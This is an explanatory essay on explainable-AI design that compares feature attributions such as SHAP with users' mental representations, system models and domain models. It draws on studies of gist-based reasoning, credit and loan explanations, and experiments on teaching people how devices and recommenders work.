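# Designing machine learning tools around users' mental representations: the arguments and the evidence

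## What explanation tools show and what users have in mind

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field of research that tries to make AI systems understandable to people. Most of its tools start from the system, showing which inputs counted most towards an output or what some part of a neural network responds to. Researchers who study how people use computers have argued that design should also start from the person reading the explanation, particularly what that person already has in mind. They disagree about what "in mind" refers to. Other researchers think an explanation has to begin with the model, whatever its reader believes.

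### Reading a feature attribution

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. A bank might train one by giving a learning program the records of past borrowers and whether each one repaid. The program adjusts the weights until the function's outputs fit those records, and the bank then runs the function on new applicants. A person can read a function with half a dozen weights directly. But neural networks and large collections of decision trees perform so many operations that inspecting the weights no longer reveals what each input does, as Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*.

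In *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, an overview of the field, Liao and Varshney (2022) distinguish three kinds of explanation tools. Some approximate the model's overall logic with something simpler, such as a short decision tree. Others explain a single output, and others show how the output would change with a different input. Most of what these tools display comes from the model's internals: its weights, its activations (the values that pass through a network as it runs), the features it has learned to detect, and the influence of each input.

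For a single output the usual explanation is a feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed. SHAP, LIME and LRP are widely used methods for computing one. Suppose that a bank's model scores applicants from 0 to 100 and the bank lends to anyone who reaches 50. One applicant scores 40, and the tool produces the following (the numbers are invented):

| | Points |
|---|---|
| Baseline (average score of all applicants) | 62 |
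| Income | +8 |
| Late payments | −21 |
| Existing debt | −9 |
| **This applicant's score** | **40** |

Methods of this kind guarantee that the column adds up. *The Explanation Game* (2019) gives the general form as f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φ_M, where f(x) is the model's output for the input x, φ₀ is the baseline and each remaining φ is the contribution of one of the M inputs. The −21 therefore describes this applicant compared with the average. Another person with the same late payments could get a different figure, because the effect of one input may depend on the others.

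SHAP takes its scores from the Shapley value, a rule in game theory for dividing a joint profit among the people who earned it. For each input, the tool compares the model's output with and without that input, alongside every combination of the other inputs, and takes a weighted average of the differences. SLDS LMU's *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a set of lecture slides from Munich, works through a model of bicycle hire with three inputs: humidity, temperature and wind speed. Adding humidity raises the prediction by 120 when neither of the other inputs is present and by 91 when only wind speed is. It lowers the prediction by 27 when only temperature is present and by 50 when both are. The 120 and the −50 each get a weight of one third and the other two differences a sixth each, which gives humidity a score of +34. The score does not show that humidity raised the prediction in two settings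 and lowered it in two.

A model usually cannot run with an input missing, so the tool has to fill in some value, and the choice of value changes the scores. Chen and colleagues give the example of a simple model that uses height, weight and gender, where the tool replaces any missing input with zero. In two equivalent versions of the model, the same man's gender contributes 0 if men are coded as 0 and −10 if men are coded as 1.

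Tools more often draw the replacement values from real data. If the values come from people who resemble the applicant on the remaining inputs, an input the model never uses may receive credit because it is correlated with one the model does use. Drawing from all applicants avoids this. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) compares the two methods on records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, by letting each applicant reset the highest-ranked inputs to their average values. The rankings based on all applicants led to changes that drastically altered the model's prediction. The choice of method can therefore determine whether the explanation helps someone who wants to know what to change, but the chart doesn't show which method was used.

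Even a well-computed attribution only ranks the inputs and shows whether their present values pushed the score up or down. It does not establish what would happen if a value changed, or what the person being scored should do. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) tested whether people notice these limits, using an imagined application for a higher credit card limit. Of their 316 participants, 54 worked from a SHAP chart and a brief note about it. They correctly answered 67.6% of the questions that could be answered from the chart, but recognised only 28.7% of those that could not. A chatbot that pointed out the chart's limits and then supplied a more suitable explanation raised this recognition rate to 65.7%.

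Interviews with nine other people suggest why. When the chart lacked the information they wanted, they made up a rule for how it worked and used it to infer the answer. One person reasoned that because three inputs had contributed negatively, their values must be low and needed to go up. That rule would wrongly imply that the applicant in the table above should pay late more often.

### Three meanings of "the user's mental model"

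What people already have in mind evidently affects what they learn from an explanation. The usual name for this is "the user's mental model", but the literature uses that phrase, or a similar one, for three different things.

The meaning a person takes from a particular output is best called a mental representation. For example, an applicant reads that she scored 40 and needed 50. She may remember this as "they turned me down, and it wasn't close". Psychologists would call that the gist, as opposed to a verbatim representation of the figure 40.

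The second is a person's working idea of how the system behaves or works inside. This is the standard use of "mental model" in the study of computer systems, and *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) defines it for this field as "a user's understanding of the AI system". Liao and Varshney treat it as the basis for predicting what a system will do. Our applicant might believe that the program stops counting late payments after a year, and so expect a better score if she applied again next spring. Anyone with access to the system could check that prediction.

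The third is the user's domain model, meaning the concepts and rules of thumb that a person uses for the task itself. Whether or not a computer is involved, the applicant may think that a steady job matters more than a high salary, and that a sensible lender asks how much money is left at the end of the month. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, separate this "user domain model" from the "AI domain model", by which they mean the trained classifier. They studied the detection of fake product reviews and interviewed ten people about how they judge whether a review is genuine. Despite their distinction, they call the result the users' mental model. *Towards an Explanation Space to Align Humans and Explainable-AI Teamwork* (2021) also puts the domain model under the heading of end-users' mental models, where it advises analysts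 to find out through fieldwork how people make decisions in their task.

A person can be right on one of these counts and wrong on another. The applicant may understand that she missed the threshold by a wide margin but still be wrong about how the program treats old debts. A credit analyst could predict nearly every score and still think the program's criteria for a good borrower are foolish. A clearer statement of the result would help the applicant understand the output, while a screen that lets her change her inputs and see the new score would help her understand the system. To fit her domain model, a designer might group income, rent and debt repayments under "money left each month", whether or not the model computes that quantity. Proposals to design around users' mental models differ partly because they give priority to different parts of this understanding.

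### What different users have to do

A system's design has to account for what its users have in mind and for end-user requirements, which are the things those users must be able to do with it. The bank's loan model, for example, has to serve people with quite different jobs.

Developers need enough technical detail to find and fix faults, such as a model treating a blank income field as an income of zero. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) describes developers as having high technical knowledge and low domain knowledge, and matches them with attribution methods and tools that trace a network's internal mechanisms.

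A loan officer, by contrast, knows a lot about lending and little about machine learning. The officer has to decide whether to follow a score and may have to defend the decision later. Summarising earlier studies of finance, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026) report in *Trade-offs in Financial AI* that such staff typically need an explanation they can put in a file note to a supervisor or use to answer a regulator, rather than the full mechanics of a neural network.

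The applicant may know little about either subject and never use the system. *Measure Utility, Gain Trust* (Davis, Glenski and colleagues, 2020) calls such people "imposed users". They want to know how to challenge a decision and what to change to get a better one. Feature attributions answer these questions poorly. A counterfactual explanation addresses them directly by naming a change that would have altered the result ("with one late payment instead of four, you would have scored 52"). *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) uses credit scoring to argue that purely technical explanations do not give applicants knowledge they can act on.

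European law now supports the same conclusion. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the customer is entitled to an explanation that lets them understand and challenge the decision, and merely handing over an algorithm is not enough. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to state how far different personal data would have changed the result.

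A user's job title is a rough guide to what they need explained. Liao and Varshney observe that a doctor wants an overview of a risk-assessment system when first learning to use it, and later wants the reasons behind one patient's score. Liao and Varshney therefore prefer to sort needs by the question a user is asking. From interviews with 20 designers, Liao and collaborators collected more than 50 questions that users ask, including "why", "why not", "what if" and "how to be that". Some of the questions are about training data and performance, and no account of the model's internals would answer those.

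### Comparing mental models at work

Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies in banking, healthcare and other industries, and found that interpretability involved several groups of people. They sorted these people into model builders, model consumers, and "model breakers", who know the subject well enough to notice when a model has gone wrong. The interviewees spent much of their effort working out what the others expected and comparing it with the model's behaviour and their own understanding. Much interpretability research instead considers one person and one model, and counts the model as interpretable if its behaviour matches that person's expectations.

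Some of this happened before a model existed. A data scientist in banking described asking business staff at the outset to explain, in their own words, what they thought drove the outcome. Another interviewee's team found that many of its users' expectations were simply about the direction of an effect, for example that a higher grade should never count against a candidate. The team could build such a rule into the model as a constraint and guarantee to users that it held. The rule came from the users' domain model, and the guarantee gave them one accurate belief about the system.

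The comparisons also exposed disagreements that someone had to resolve. One consultant used the word "superstition" for false beliefs about the data that clients took for granted. Hong and colleagues noticed that the machine learning experts often settled such cases by their own sense of the correct answer. This is a reason for caution about both designing from whatever users believe and relying on the experts' judgment.

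People's interests also affected what they wanted from explanations. At one bank, the representatives who dealt with customers wanted explanations that would help them turn a refused loan into an approved one. The data scientist in banking said that sales staff were often more curious about a refusal than the customer was.

Seventeen of the 22 interview participants were data scientists or machine learning engineers, so the interviews mostly contain builders' descriptions of users' mental models. That makes them weak evidence of what a user such as a loan applicant thinks, though they are good evidence of what interpretability work involved at these companies around 2020.

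In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 250 end-users of generative AI, 94 builders and 56 policymakers. The groups wanted much the same from transparency, chiefly accuracy and privacy, but only 28% of end-users said that current practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers. The survey recorded opinions about how well current practices serve people, so it doesn't show whether builders understand the systems any better.

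Other studies identify more things that people want explained. The literature review in *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) finds that people want to understand the input data as well as the model's behaviour. For example, an applicant might ask what the bank counts as a late payment. In *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (2026), participants from medicine and education also wanted to know about the other people involved in a decision. One thought it important that school counsellors consult teachers before placing a student based on an AI system's output. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) takes a view close to that of Hong and colleagues, proposing that the results of interpretability research should help people in different roles communicate. A clinician's complaint about an unreliable explanation could then lead engineers to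 a fault.

Researchers have reached four different conclusions about where design should start. Some argue that a tool should convey what an output means, in the simple form that a person will remember and use. Others argue that users need a mental model of the system accurate enough for them to predict what it will do and know when to rely on it. A third group argues that explanations should use the concepts and rules of thumb that people already apply to the task. A fourth argues that an explanation must start from the model's computation, because it has to be faithful to what the model did before anyone adapts it to an audience.

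## The view that tools should convey what an output means

*Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) makes a detailed case for conveying meaning. David Broniatowski, an engineering researcher at George Washington University, wrote the report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It reviews psychology, computer science and engineering and contains no new experiment. Broniatowski's earlier *Communicating Meaning in the Intelligence Enterprise* (2019) applied the same psychology to how intelligence analysts present their findings to policy makers.

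A car's "check engine" light may come on because the car's computer has detected an irregular flow of fuel. The driver needs to know that a mechanic should look at the car. Broniatowski calls an account of the cause an explanation, and the driver's understanding of what the light means an interpretation. In this usage, a system is explainable if people can find out how it produced an output, and interpretable if they can tell what the output means for the decision they have to make.

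The argument has four steps:

1. People prefer to decide on the gist of information rather than its exact form.
2. Machine learning models produce verbatim detail.
3. Describing the mechanism behind an output is a different task from conveying what the output means.
4. Explainability and interpretability are therefore separate requirements.

### Fuzzy-trace theory

The claim that people make decisions based on gist comes from fuzzy-trace theory, which the psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd developed to explain memory and reasoning. According to the theory, a person who sees information stores several mental representations of it at about the same time, one verbatim and the others holding the gist at different levels of precision. Someone who reads that a model is 52.37% accurate may store that figure, the ordinal gist that another model is more accurate, and the categorical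 gist that this one has essentially no accuracy. Gist depends on context. Reyna (2012), in *A new intuitionism*, points out that a 20% chance of rain is low but a 20% chance of a heart attack is high.

Reyna and a colleague tested psychologists' earlier view that people first store the exact wording, then extract its meaning, or gist, and forget the words. People read sentences such as "The bird is in the cage" and "The cage is under the table". Later, they sometimes "recognised" a sentence they had only inferred, such as "The bird is under the table". If the gist came from the stored wording, recognition of the sentences they had read should have been correlated with recognition of the inferred ones. Soon after reading, the two were statistically independent. A week later they were correlated, apparently because people were by then judging both kinds of sentence by their gist. For designers,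 this means giving someone a more exact figure does not necessarily give them a clearer idea of what it means.

The theory also predicts which representation a person will use. People begin with the simplest distinction, typically between some and none, and move to a more precise one only if the simple one fails to separate the options. Reyna (2018), in *When Irrational Biases Are Smart*, illustrates this with two choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953:

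| Choice | Option | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| First | A: $1 million for certain | $1,000,000 |
| | B: 89% chance of $1 million, 10% chance of $5 million, 1% chance of nothing | $1,390,000 |
| Second | C: 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing | $110,000 |
| | D: 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing | $500,000 |

Many people choose A and then D. This combination violates the standard theory of rational choice, because the only difference between the pairs is that an 89% chance of $1 million in both A and B becomes an 89% chance of nothing in both C and D. On Reyna's account, people choose A because it means "some money", while B means "some money or none". C and D both mean "some money or none", so people make an ordinal comparison between less money and more money, and choose D.

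### Evidence from framing experiments

Much of the evidence comes from a problem that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made famous. A disease threatens 600 people. One group of participants chooses between saving 200 for certain and taking a one-third chance of saving all 600, with a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Another group sees the same options described as deaths, and chooses between 400 people dying for certain and a one-third chance that nobody dies, with a two-thirds chance that all 600 do. People tend to choose certainty when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths. Prospect theory, Tversky and Kahneman's own account, attributes this framing effect to the way people perceive the sizes of gains, losses and probabilities, so if it is right, the numbers are essential to the effect.

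In *Fuzzy-trace theory and framing effects in choice* (1991), Reyna and Brainerd removed the numbers from the choices and still found a framing effect. Reyna reports that it was largest when vague words replaced both the outcomes and the probabilities. In other experiments they kept the numbers but moved part of the gamble into the background information. The framing effect disappeared when people compared 200 saved with a one-third chance of 600 saved, and it grew when they compared 200 saved with a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Fuzzy-trace theory predicts both results, because the contrast between saving some people and saving none was absent from the first comparison and prominent in the second. FORRT's *Risky choice framing*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records a successful 2021 replication of a similar test.

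People may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the certain option look better than it is. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, tested this explanation by adding the word "exactly" and still found a strong framing effect.

But gist does not explain all of the framing effect. In *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, DeKay (2026) gave versions of these problems to 1,697 American adults. With the usual wording, participants chose the gamble 23.8% of the time when the options described gains and 47.5% when they described losses. Some participants instead saw complete descriptions, which spelled out both the good and the bad side of each option. If gist explained everything, the effect should then vanish, because the contrasts between some and none would cancel out. It shrank, but participants still chose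 the gamble 25.0% of the time for gains and 34.9% for losses. The three versions of fuzzy-trace theory that DeKay tested all predicted choices reasonably well overall, but none predicted this remaining difference. A rival account did, by treating "400 people will not be saved" as a milder statement than "no people will be saved".

These results support a strong tendency to decide on gist, but they come from problems in which the options usually have the same expected value, so people have no numerical reason to prefer either. Reyna notes that the preference weakens when the other option is numerically better, and that this depends partly on how good a person is with numbers. A loan officer comparing applicants who scored 40 and 49, by contrast, has a reason to look at the figures.

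### Choosing between four classifiers

Broniatowski applies the theory to a choice between models. A social media platform wants to detect malicious accounts and remove them automatically, and has these invented results for four classifiers:

| Classifier | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 26.7% | 56.3% | 89.7% | 69.2% |
| Support vector machine | 73.2% | 100% | 71.6% | 83.4% |
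| k-nearest-neighbour | 52.4% | 83.4% | 63.7% | 72.2% |
| Logistic regression | 90.7% | 85.9% | 61.7% | 71.8% |

Accuracy is the share of all accounts that a classifier labels correctly. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are malicious, and recall is the share of malicious accounts that it flags. The F1 score combines precision P and recall R into one number, 2PR/(P + R).

A novice who goes by the F1 score will pick the support vector machine. Broniatowski's expert starts with what the figures mean. If the two classes are equally common, guessing gets half the answers right, so k-nearest-neighbour's accuracy of 52.4% is little better than guessing, and the expert rules it out. Naive Bayes is only 26.7% accurate, but its output is still informative, because swapping its two labels would make it right 73.3% of the time.

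The expert then considers the classifier's purpose. Removing an innocent account is worse than missing a malicious one, so precision matters most. The expert finds the support vector machine's perfect precision "too good to be true", because a classifier can achieve it by flagging only a few obvious cases, and chooses logistic regression.

The example shows how much background knowledge a person needs to interpret a number, but its last step is doubtful. With a recall of 71.6%, the support vector machine flags nearly three-quarters of the malicious accounts rather than a handful, and it beats logistic regression on both precision and recall. A perfect score is a good reason to check for a fault, such as test cases that were also in the training data, but it is not enough to reject the model. Swapping the labels of Naive Bayes would make it miss the 89.7% of malicious accounts that it originally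 flagged.

The table also contradicts itself. When two classes are equally common, precision and recall determine accuracy:

accuracy = ½ × [1 + R − R(1 − P)/P]

For the four classifiers, in the order of the table, this gives about 60%, 86%, 76% and 76%. K-nearest-neighbour would be far better than a coin toss and at least as accurate as logistic regression. The slip does not weaken Broniatowski's general point about meaning, but readers have to work through the exact figures to notice the slip.

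### Whether models output only verbatim detail

Broniatowski contrasts people, who store gist and detail side by side, with algorithms, which apply fixed mathematical rules. Deep neural networks form abstract representations of their data, but they derive these from more concrete ones, whereas fuzzy-trace theory holds that people encode both at once. This claim about how models compute does not settle what users see, since a bank can display "refused" instead of 40, and a language model can put a result into everyday words.

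*Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* (2026) compares gist and verbatim feedback from a conversational AI system, so the system's designers could evidently produce either kind. Verbatim feedback encouraged people to keep checking, and they explored more when the evidence was ambiguous.

A short message can still fail to convey a gist. "Refused" is brief and categorical, but it leaves the applicant unsure how serious the result is and what to do next. Broniatowski expects an interpretation to connect the output with a person's goals and values. The claim about verbatim output is therefore more convincing for tools that display a bare score or chart than for tools whose designers have already put the result in context.

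### Mechanism and meaning in a rental application

Suppose an algorithm recommends rejecting someone who has applied to rent a flat. An explanation, in Broniatowski's sense, would give the model's coefficients, insert the applicant's details and show that the resulting probability of success falls below the threshold. An interpretation would be that the applicant looks like a risk because they have no rental history, and that the remedy is to establish one. The applicant can use this without knowing anything about machine learning, as long as they know enough about renting to see why landlords care about past tenancies.

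The two tasks differ, but here the interpretation depends on a fact about the mechanism. "You have no rental history" is useful only if the missing history lowered the score. Otherwise the applicant could spend a year building up a history and get the same answer. Broniatowski quotes American credit rules that require lenders to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A designer may treat interpretability as a separate requirement but cannot meet it without knowing something about how the model reached its output.

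On this view, feature attributions do not explain or interpret a model's output well. Broniatowski regards SHAP and LIME as giving people another stimulus, which they must then explain or interpret for themselves. In the loan example, the applicant cannot tell from the −21 for late payments how the model calculates a score or how worried to be. This is consistent with Xuan and colleagues' finding that people made up rules to get from a SHAP chart to the answers they wanted.

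Broniatowski goes further and proposes that people encode explanations and interpretations in parallel, as distinct mental representations. The memory experiments support this only indirectly, because they compared exact wording with meaning, and an account of a mechanism is not exact wording. Broniatowski concedes that explanations are not necessarily verbatim, only closer to it. Gleaves, Schwartz and Broniatowski presented the idea as a hypothesis in *The Role of Individual User Differences in Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning* (2020). In *Evaluating the Explainability and Interpretability of AI Systems* (2025), Broniatowski, Reyna and colleagues were still setting out to fill a gap in the psychological measurement of the two.

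### Deriving requirements from a system's purpose

Broniatowski turns the distinction into a design method by borrowing the abstraction hierarchy of Jens Rasmussen, an engineer who studied how technical experts think about complex systems such as nuclear power plants. The hierarchy describes one system at several levels, from its purpose down to its physical parts. The levels below are the ones Broniatowski gives for a system that recommends loans. The requirements are invented examples of what might belong at each level.

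| Level | In the loan system | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Recommending loans | Staff can justify each recommendation to the applicant |
| Abstract function | Determining a credit score | At least 85% of predictions about repayment are correct |
| General function | Running a deep neural network | A blank income field does not count as zero income |
| Physical function | Carrying out the computation | A score appears within two seconds |
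| Physical form | Workstation and data storage | The drives hold ten years of records |

Asking "how?" leads down the table. The system recommends loans by determining a credit score, and it determines the score by running a neural network. Asking "why?" leads back up, since the system runs the network to determine a score. In Broniatowski's terms, explanations answer "how" and interpretations answer "why".

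A designer following this method starts with the purpose and works down. The requirements near the top should be "solution neutral", meaning they state what the system has to achieve without specifying the technique. "The system must display SHAP values" is not solution neutral, because it specifies a technique. A solution-neutral requirement would be "An applicant who reads the notice can tell how far short they fell and what would improve their chances", which a team could check by asking applicants.

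The hierarchy has a weakness when applied to lending. Rasmussen worked with technical experts, who could broadly agree on what a power plant was for. Banks and applicants want different things from a loan system, and Broniatowski's hierarchy puts the bank's purpose, recommending loans, at the top.

### Different uses of the same two words

NIST adopted much the same distinction in its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations published in 2023. The framework defines explainability as a representation of the mechanisms underlying a system's operation, and interpretability as the meaning of its output in the context of the purpose it was designed for. It associates explainability with how a system made a decision, and interpretability with why it did so and what the decision means to the user. However, the framework lists "explainable and interpretable" as a single characteristic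 of trustworthy AI.

Other researchers define interpretability and explainability differently. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues for models that people can understand directly, calls a model interpretable if its form is restricted so that it is useful to someone or obeys what is known about the subject. In her usage, an explainable model relies on a second model built afterwards to account for a black box. Atf and Lewis describe interpretability as analysing a system's underlying reasoning, and explainability as describing the factors behind a decision. They therefore use interpretability to refer to a system's internal workings, whereas Broniatowski uses it to refer to what an output means.

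The argument would work equally well with "meaning" and "mechanism" in place of the disputed terms, so the disagreement over words does not refute it, but the disagreement does cause practical problems. If a bank orders an "interpretable" loan model, a supplier who follows Rudin might deliver a short list of rules, while one who follows NIST might deliver a clearer letter to applicants. Broniatowski would not call the list interpretable just because it is simple, since a reader may still be unable to relate the rules to a decision.

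### Who decides which gist is right

A harder problem is that one output can have several reasonable gists. Broniatowski imagines a system that advises doctors on antibiotics for sore throats and similar infections. For one patient, it puts the probability of a bacterial illness at 5–10%. The gist could be conveyed by a message that antibiotics are almost certain not to help, may have unpleasant side effects, and could harm other people by promoting resistance if used needlessly. But Broniatowski accepts that an expert physician might decide for the same patient that "it's better to be safe than sorry", because the physician sees a small chance of a serious problem rather than practically no chance of a benefit.

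Both readings get the number right. Reyna observes that clinicians think mainly of the individual patient, while public health officials think of averages across a population. Whoever writes the message has to choose between these views, and the framing experiments suggest that the wording will affect what readers do.

Broniatowski proposes eliciting the relevant categories from experts and the relevant values from users, and tailoring the output to different groups. This would at least base the choice on evidence about the people concerned, but it does not resolve conflicts between their values. Broniatowski also notes that earlier expert systems, which followed rules collected from specialists, failed to scale because such distinctions were so hard to elicit. The report leaves open whether software could match outputs to gists by itself or would need specialists to supervise the matching.

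Broniatowski argues that even experts may not need the full detail, because they rely on gist more than novices do, having learned from experience which distinctions matter. *Developmental Reversals in Risky Decision Making* supports the claim that experts rely more on gist. Given 30 risky choices, intelligence agents showed larger framing effects than college students and were more confident in their decisions. But this result also casts doubt on whether experts can manage without the detail, since the wording of identical outcomes affected the agents' choices more than the students'.

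Experts may also need the detail to catch a model's mistakes. Broniatowski describes a model of pneumonia risk that had learned to treat asthma as a sign of lower risk. Hospitals had been sending asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where they did so well that asthma looked protective in the data. Because the model showed each input's effect separately, medical experts could spot the odd result and work out its cause. Broniatowski says that such an explanation helps people debug a model or decide whether to trust it, but may not help a doctor decide how to treat a particular patient. But a doctor has to decide whether to trust the score before using it, and one who saw only "low risk" on the screen would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

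## The view that users need an accurate model of the system

A doctor who suspects that a risk score is wrong needs some idea of how the system arrives at its scores. Many researchers in human–computer interaction think that explanation tools should show users how a system works and correct their mistaken ideas about it. They judge an explanation by whether users can afterwards predict what the system will do, and fix or overrule it when it goes wrong. Stumpf, in a set of lecture slides titled *Explainable AI*, defines interpretability as a user's ability to build a mental model that guides their use of the system. Broniatowski used "interpretability" for knowing what an output means.

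### Origins of the idea

The psychologist Kenneth Craik wrote of "small scale models" that people use to understand the world and predict what will happen, and Philip Johnson-Laird developed the idea in a 1983 book. *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, a US National Academies report from the late 1980s, adds that a person can "run" such a model by trying out an action mentally before taking it. The loan applicant does this when she wonders whether paying off her credit card before reapplying would raise her score.

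Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist who studied everyday devices, pointed out that a device's designer and its users have different models of it. The designer knows how it works, while users have to guess from the controls and the display. Norman described learners who pressed a calculator's clear key several times when once was enough.

Experience with a system does not reliably give users an accurate model of it. The National Academies report describes a study in which students who were used to calculators predicted the results of pressing various keys. Some expected the calculator to work out an answer as soon as they pressed a number, others when they pressed a key such as plus, and others only when they pressed equals.

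### Learning a control panel with and without a diagram

People can use many devices without knowing how they work. Kieras and Bovair (1983), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, give the example of the telephone, which almost anyone can use to call overseas. They suspected that knowing how a device works helps only if people can use that knowledge to infer what to do, and they ran experiments that also appeared in a 1984 journal article.

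Their device was a panel with a power switch, a selector, two buttons and four indicator lights. The aim was to make one of the lights flash. Forty people learned ten procedures, two for normal conditions and eight for malfunctions. Half learned by rote, while the others first studied a diagram and a short text that presented the panel as the controls for a spaceship's weapon, the phaser bank. Power flowed from the ship through a booster to two accumulators, and the selector and buttons sent it from one accumulator to the phaser bank.

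| | Learned by rote | Studied the diagram first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn a procedure | 270 seconds | 194 seconds |
| Correct responses across three tests | 67% | 80% |
| Use of a shortcut where one existed, a week later | 16% | 48% |

People who knew the path of the power from the diagram could work out the shortcuts. For example, if the booster's light stays off when the power is on, no power can reach either accumulator, so pressing a button is pointless. The procedure that everyone had learned for this fault included pressing one anyway and took seven steps, where four were enough.

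In a second experiment, ten people had to discover the procedures for themselves. On their first run, those who had not studied the diagram tried an average of 23.1 actions per malfunction, compared with 9.2 for those who had. By their third run, after learning through trial and error, the people without the diagram needed only 8.2.

*A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model* (Kieras, 1984) separated the kinds of information in the lesson in an experiment with 30 people. Those who learned which controls governed which part of the power's path needed an average of 6.3 actions, with or without the spaceship story, compared with 21.0 for those who did not. Half of the people in the slower group had studied the imaginary physics of phasers, which did not significantly help.

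The information therefore had to be relevant rather than deep. For a loan applicant, learning how training adjusts a model's weights would be like learning the phaser physics. Learning how long a late payment counts against her would be more like learning the wiring, because she could use it to decide when to reapply.

The diagram did not prevent every mistake. When the phaser bank was faulty, most people in both groups of the first experiment tried the second accumulator, although an indicator showed that the main one was working. The device was also far simpler than a modern AI system, since everything worth knowing about it could fit on a single page.

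### Functional and structural models

Researchers often distinguish functional mental models, which cover what a system does and how to use it, from structural ones, which cover how it works inside and why it behaves as it does. An applicant with a functional model of the loan system knows that she enters her details and receives a score. If she also knows that the system compares her debts with her income and takes both figures from a credit agency's file, she has part of a structural model.

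A functional model is often enough until something unexpected happens. Suppose the applicant's score falls although nothing in her life has changed. If she knows about the file, she can check it for an error.

The National Academies report makes a similar point about "surrogates", which are models that predict a system's outputs perfectly but don't represent how it produces them, and so can't explain them. Metaphors do offer explanations, but these can mislead. New users of word processors often thought of them as typewriters, which helped them with the letter keys but confused them about the return key.

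A designer who accepts this view still has to decide how much of the system's structure to teach. Stumpf's slides reproduce a process from Eiband and colleagues (2018) in which designers first ask a company's staff how the system works. They then find out how users think it works, and choose a "target mental model" containing the parts that users want to understand. Finally, they build prototypes and check whether users' understanding has moved towards the target.

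### Teaching people how a music recommender works

*Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012) tested whether a structural model helps people correct a machine learning system. The 62 participants used an internet radio program that chose songs for them. They could rate a song or give instructions such as "strongly prefer garage rock artists". Everyone had a 15-minute lesson on the controls. Thirty participants had another 15 minutes on how the program chose songs, including how it judged how similar artists were from the words people used to describe them. Someone who understands this might realise that an unusual word such as "Merseybeat" steers the program better than a common one such as "oldies".

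Participants then used the program as they liked for five days. Before and after, they answered six multiple-choice questions about which action would best achieve a given goal. A correct answer earned between 1 and 4 points, depending on how many of the options the person felt able to rule out, and a wrong answer lost the same amount. The people who had the extra lesson scored significantly higher both times. Neither group's average changed significantly between the two tests, so the lesson's effect lasted, and using the program taught people little about how it worked.

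The evidence that understanding helped people correct the program is weaker. Neither the extra lesson nor the final score predicted how satisfied people were with their playlists. People whose scores rose more tended to feel that adjusting the program had been more worth the effort, but the rise accounted for only 7% of the variation in that rating.

Among people who had the extra lesson, those whose mental models improved more also made more adjustments. Kulesza and colleagues take this as a sign that better mental models led to better corrections. The influence could run the other way, with people learning from the adjustments they made. Kulesza and colleagues reply that people without the extra lesson showed no such correlation, which is reasonable, but a correlation among 30 people cannot establish the direction of influence. The experiment also could not measure objectively how good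 the corrections were, since only the listener can say whether a song was a good choice.

### Soundness and completeness

Most products cannot offer a 15-minute lesson from a researcher, so a designer has to decide what to put in a written explanation. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) distinguished two qualities of such explanations. Soundness is how truthfully each part describes the system, and completeness is how much of the system the explanation describes. If a credit score also depends on debt, "Your late payments lowered your score" may be sound but is incomplete, while "Your score depends only on your late payments" would be unsound.

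The recommender in the study worked in two stages. It found artists by searching about 200,000 listeners for people with tastes similar to the participant's, then used 100 decision trees to predict which of those artists' songs the participant would like. Seventeen people listened to their recommendations and read explanations on paper. The soundest version described the actual set of trees and showed a sample of them, while the least sound replaced them with a single rule about one feature, such as loudness. The most complete versions included a flow chart of the whole process and all 15 similar listeners, while the least complete left out the flow chart and showed only five listeners.

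| Soundness | Completeness | Understanding | Trust in the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Three of the four best scores | Mostly high |
| Medium | Medium | Mostly near the bottom | Mixed |
| High | Low | Among the worst scores | Higher than with low soundness |
| Low | High | Second-best average | The three lowest ratings |

The researchers had expected the medium version to offer the best balance. But completeness seemed to help more than soundness, and people who read the more complete explanations also found them more worth the effort. Detailed descriptions of the trees raised more questions than they answered unless the reader also had an overview of the process. At the other extreme, some readers of the one-feature rule found it implausible. One could not understand why the program kept using loudness and ignoring everything else.

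Even participants who received the best explanations still had misconceptions. Every participant had a full list of the song features that the program used, yet each at some point thought it had other information, such as the singer's tone of voice.

Only four or five people read each version, so these comparisons are suggestive at best. The experiment measured whether people understood the recommender, not whether they could improve it.

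### Correcting a classifier through its explanations

Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues tested this in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to personalize interactive machine learning* (2015), using a method they call explanatory debugging. The system explains each of its predictions, and the user explains any correction back to the system.

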